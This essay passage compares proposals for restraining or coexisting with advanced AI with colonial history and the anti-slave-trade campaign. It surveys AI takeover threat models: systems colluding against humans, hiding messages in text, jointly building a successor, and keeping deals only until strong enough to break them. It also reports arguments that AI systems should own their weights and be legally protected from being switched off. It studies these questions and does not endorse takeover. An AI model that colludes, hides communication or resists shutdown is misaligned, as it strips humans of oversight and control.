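Rules among AI systems also require several systems to survive. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first powerful system wins outright if *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *L* is how far its rival lags behind, and *D* is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival is months behind and an attack takes days to prepare, the first system nearly always wins. One set of illustrative guesses like these gives at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. The model assumes that the two systems cannot avoid a fight by bargaining. If they can, more systems would survive,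 but they could also make bargains at humans' expense.

Other writers want to give AI systems legal rights so that the systems have less reason to fight humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law is likely to trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though the conflict would do great harm. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can.

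*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting a digital agent a crime and give the agent ownership of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and of the computers it runs on. An AI system that nobody could lawfully switch off would have less to gain from a violent takeover. If one attempted a takeover anyway, humans and the other AI systems would share an interest in stopping it.

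Sekatskaya also compares companies' ownership of AI systems to slavery. She argues that slave owners' claims to own people did not show that those people lacked personhood, and that companies' claims to own AI systems do not settle whether those systems are persons. In her comparison, AI systems are in the position of the captives, and humans decide how much freedom to give them.

### The colonial reply

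In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, answered Hanson in a comment on a post about how easily AI systems might coordinate. He quoted the comment in 2022 in a LessWrong discussion, *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. Kokotajlo imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe, who says that the tribe can benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans just by registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power. Kokotajlo writes that the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", because the Europeans divided up other continents more or less peacefully even though they fought each other constantly. He expects AI systems to exclude humans from their deals in the same way, even while competing furiously.

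Some African rulers tried more or less what the prophet recommends. The chiefs of Gallinas appealed to the law of nations against the British blockade in 1840, but later signed treaties, by their own account at gunpoint. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations, but Italy still conquered it.

Law did sometimes protect outsiders. Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli had treaties with European governments for nearly two centuries, while their corsairs were dangerous and Britain needed their supplies. The bombardment of Algiers came soon after Britain stopped needing those supplies.

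This is roughly what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) would predict. The paper argues that deals last when both sides benefit enough, or when neither can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. An AI system that wants to preserve itself might make a deal with humans while it is too weak to defeat them, but would probably keep the deal only until it was strong enough to do so. The paper adds that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group.

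Kokotajlo (2020) writes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that the conquistadors' case "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". Hanson could reply that millions of immigrants live safely under laws they had no part in writing. But immigrants usually live among people who can imagine being in their place, and it isn't clear that an AI system could imagine being in a human's.

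### Would rival systems side with each other?

Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, thinks it quite implausible that all advanced AI systems would merge into one and so escape the checks that competition provides. Against this, Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks they would not need to merge. In his view, twenty superintelligent systems with different goals could cooperate with each other and leave out humans, who could not join because they could not reason reliably about the systems' code.

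In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), the blogger Thane Ruthenis describes several ways such an alliance could form. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. They might hide messages in ordinary text. They might also work out how to write down their values exactly and build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of them. Each system could check the successor's code before handing over its resources. Humans could not make this check, because in this scenario they have not learned how to tell what an AI system values. Systems that had built such a successor would have little use for property law, so it could hardly protect humans.

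Ruthenis thinks a simpler explanation is enough. He describes two industrial nations that hate each other and both want a tribe's land. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. One mentions the offer to win a point in some other negotiation. The other becomes suspicious and makes a better offer, and they end up dividing the land between them. They can do this without any loyalty to each other because they have more chances to adjust the deal, and the tribe is absent when they do.

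At Brussels in 1890, Britain and France settled their long quarrel over searching ships by directing most of the inspections at dhows, and two European diplomats signed for the sultan of Zanzibar.

Outsiders sometimes profited from quarrels between strong powers. Ethiopia beat Italy in 1896 partly with rifles it had bought from Italy. Rivalry could also leave outsiders worse off. While the United States refused to let British officers search its ships, slave traders carried captives under the American flag. Similarly, if some AI systems enforced a rule protecting humans and others did not, anyone who wanted to break the rule could use a system that didn't enforce it.

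Guive and Kokotajlo disagree most clearly about how far an exception for humans would spread. Guive expects that robbing humans would make every AI system's property less secure. Kokotajlo thinks the division between AI systems and humans is an obvious place to draw a line. If all but one of the AI systems joined with humans against the remaining one, they would then have to decide whom to turn on next, while humans kept getting weaker.

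Nineteenth-century Europeans drew a line of this sort between "civilised nations" and everyone else. King Leopold claimed the Congo's "vacant" forests in 1891, and there is little sign that property owners in Belgium felt less secure because of it. The European merchants who protested had lost their own trade there. But Europeans did not always observe the line. Decades before Leopold's claim, Britain had seized Portuguese and Brazilian ships, although it counted both countries as civilised. A British court also held that the cession of Lagos had left its inhabitants' property rights intact. So Guive's mechanism probably has some effect, but Europeans could respect one another's property for a long time while taking other people's.

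### A rule made for the outsiders' benefit

Hanson and Kokotajlo both ask whether weaker people can use rules that the strong have made for themselves. The European powers, by contrast, banned the slave trade expressly for the benefit of Africans. Neither writer discusses the ban, so applying it to AI is an inference from the history.

The case suggests that AI systems could agree on a rule to protect humans, mean it, and still use it to control them. The navies and courts that enforced the ban on the slave trade freed roughly 177,000 people in the Atlantic. But by 1890 the same principle also supported a programme of forts, railways and troops in the African interior, and the powers gained control there by enforcing the rule rather than breaking it.

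Suppose several AI systems agreed to protect humans from engineered viruses, a purpose most humans share. They might save many lives. The same purpose could also give them reason to inspect every laboratory, read private messages and decide who could own certain equipment. If a government refused to cooperate, they could call it a danger to its own people on the same grounds, much as Europeans said that a ruler who sold captives was unfit to rule.

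Kokotajlo's warning is mainly about AI systems that do not care about humans. British abolitionists cared about the captives on slave ships, but some of them still proposed years of compulsory labour for those the navy freed. Even if humans could establish that an AI system sincerely wanted to protect them, they would still need to know what it would be willing to do to them for their own good.

This risk is much less severe than the one that worries Bengio and colleagues. Humanity would be far better off closely supervised than extinct, just as a Freetown apprentice was usually better off than a slave in Cuba. A public commitment can also help people hold the strong to account. E. D. Morel could accuse Leopold of breaking his word because Leopold had made public promises, and humans might find one AI system willing to accuse another. But the campaign against Leopold replaced his rule with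 Belgium's, and the Congolese still did not govern themselves.

### Who could invoke a rule for humans?

One could propose binding every AI system to respect human rights, for instance by a treaty or by a contract among the systems. The wording would matter less than who could bring a case and who would enforce the verdict. In 1890 a fugitive slave could claim a colonial official's protection but had nowhere to complain about the official. A human who could complain about an AI system only to that system or its allies would be in much the same position.

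Bengio and colleagues want a check that doesn't depend on the systems' promises. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an AI agent's planned action would do serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. The proposals differ considerably in what they ask humans to rely on:

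| Proposal | What would protect humans | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| One law for robots and humans (Hanson) | Robots' own need for that law | Courts and police, which robots might come to run |
| Private-law rights for AI systems (Salib and Goldstein) | Both sides' losses if peaceful dealings ended | Courts that both sides obeyed |
| Synthetic Social Contract (Sekatskaya) | Mutual policing, and AI systems' need for human society | Humans and the other AI systems |
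| Guardrail without goals (Bengio and colleagues) | A check before the agent acts | Whoever controls the guardrail |

In the first three, humans would eventually depend on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Sekatskaya thinks this is an advantage, since only another AI system could match a rebel's speed. But Bengio and colleagues point out that even friendly systems might not be able to help in time. If a hostile one released a lethal virus, a vaccine could take months or years to test and manufacture, however quickly a friendly system designed it. A right to claim damages afterwards, like the one the Brussels powers gave the owners of wrongly seized ships, would be of little use.

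The guardrail comes closest to an inspection before the voyage, but every developer would have to use it, and Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may deliberately release dangerous AI systems. A developer who refused could do what France did in 1845, when it ended British searches and promised to police its own ships. That worked fairly well for France, but one failure by an AI developer could be much more serious than one slave ship getting through.

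Humans would also want a say in changing the rules. Sekatskaya leaves the terms of her contract to broad public debate, with rights and trust growing gradually on both sides. That would give humans more of a say than Africans had at Vienna. But they would be giving up the power to switch AI systems off, and would need to secure their own remedies first.

### Where the comparison is weak

British suppression depended on voters who hated the slave trade, above all the Protestant Dissenters, whom neither main party could safely offend. AI systems might have no such constituency, and the closest equivalent would be a minority of aligned systems. A commenter replying to Ruthenis argues that partly aligned systems would naturally form a coalition around humanity, since selfish ones would have no shared purpose. He compares the partly aligned systems to the Allies in the Second World War.

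The British case gives this reply some support. Committed abolitionists were never a majority in Parliament, but they got their way when the larger parties were closely matched and their demands required little sacrifice from the others. A tenth of the AI systems might similarly achieve more for humans than one would expect from their numbers. But they could expect to lose when protecting humans required large sacrifices from the rest. Officials in Northern Nigeria put off freeing slaves for a similar reason.

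Europeans also wanted African labour, and AI systems might not want human labour. That would remove the motive for some of the worst abuses in the history, such as the rubber quotas in the Congo. People the navy freed generally did best in the villages of Sierra Leone, where no large export crop needed workers. However, a government that needs workers has at least some reason to keep them alive. Bengio and colleagues compare AI systems to an invasive species that displaces a native one, whereas a predator needs its prey to survive. Sekatskaya answers that AI systems will need humans to maintain power grids and supply chains. That may be true for some time, though she accepts that robots might eventually do the work. Humans would then still occupy land and use energy that AI systems might want.

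The largest difference between the two cases is that humans build AI systems. At present, companies also own these systems, and people write the laws that govern them. Africans did not train European diplomats or own the ships that carried them. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Hanson makes a related point about comparing humans to horses, noting that horses did not build humans and that humans did not begin as the servants of particular horses in a horse society.

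Kokotajlo replies with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis. In 1500 the Atlanteans are about as advanced as the ancient Greeks, and cliffs protect their whole coast, so Europeans can land only with permission. The Atlanteans hire some Europeans as craftsmen and servants and buy others as slaves. Their religion lets them use European tools but forbids them to understand how the tools work. This ban represents humans' inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would have lost control long before then, although the Europeans had arrived on Atlantean terms.

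The West African coast is an example, though a looser one. For centuries, European traders there accepted rules that African rulers and merchants had set, because they could not trade otherwise. European governments still conquered the region once they had steamers, better guns and reasons to use them. But nobody in Africa had chosen what those governments wanted, whereas developers have at least some influence over what an AI system values. Kokotajlo agrees that building the systems is "a huge advantage", but only if people learn to align them or limit what they can do.

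People also have time to set terms while they still hold legal power over AI systems. Dosunmu of Lagos had no such opportunity in 1861, when British officers gave him a week to accept an annexation they had already decided on.
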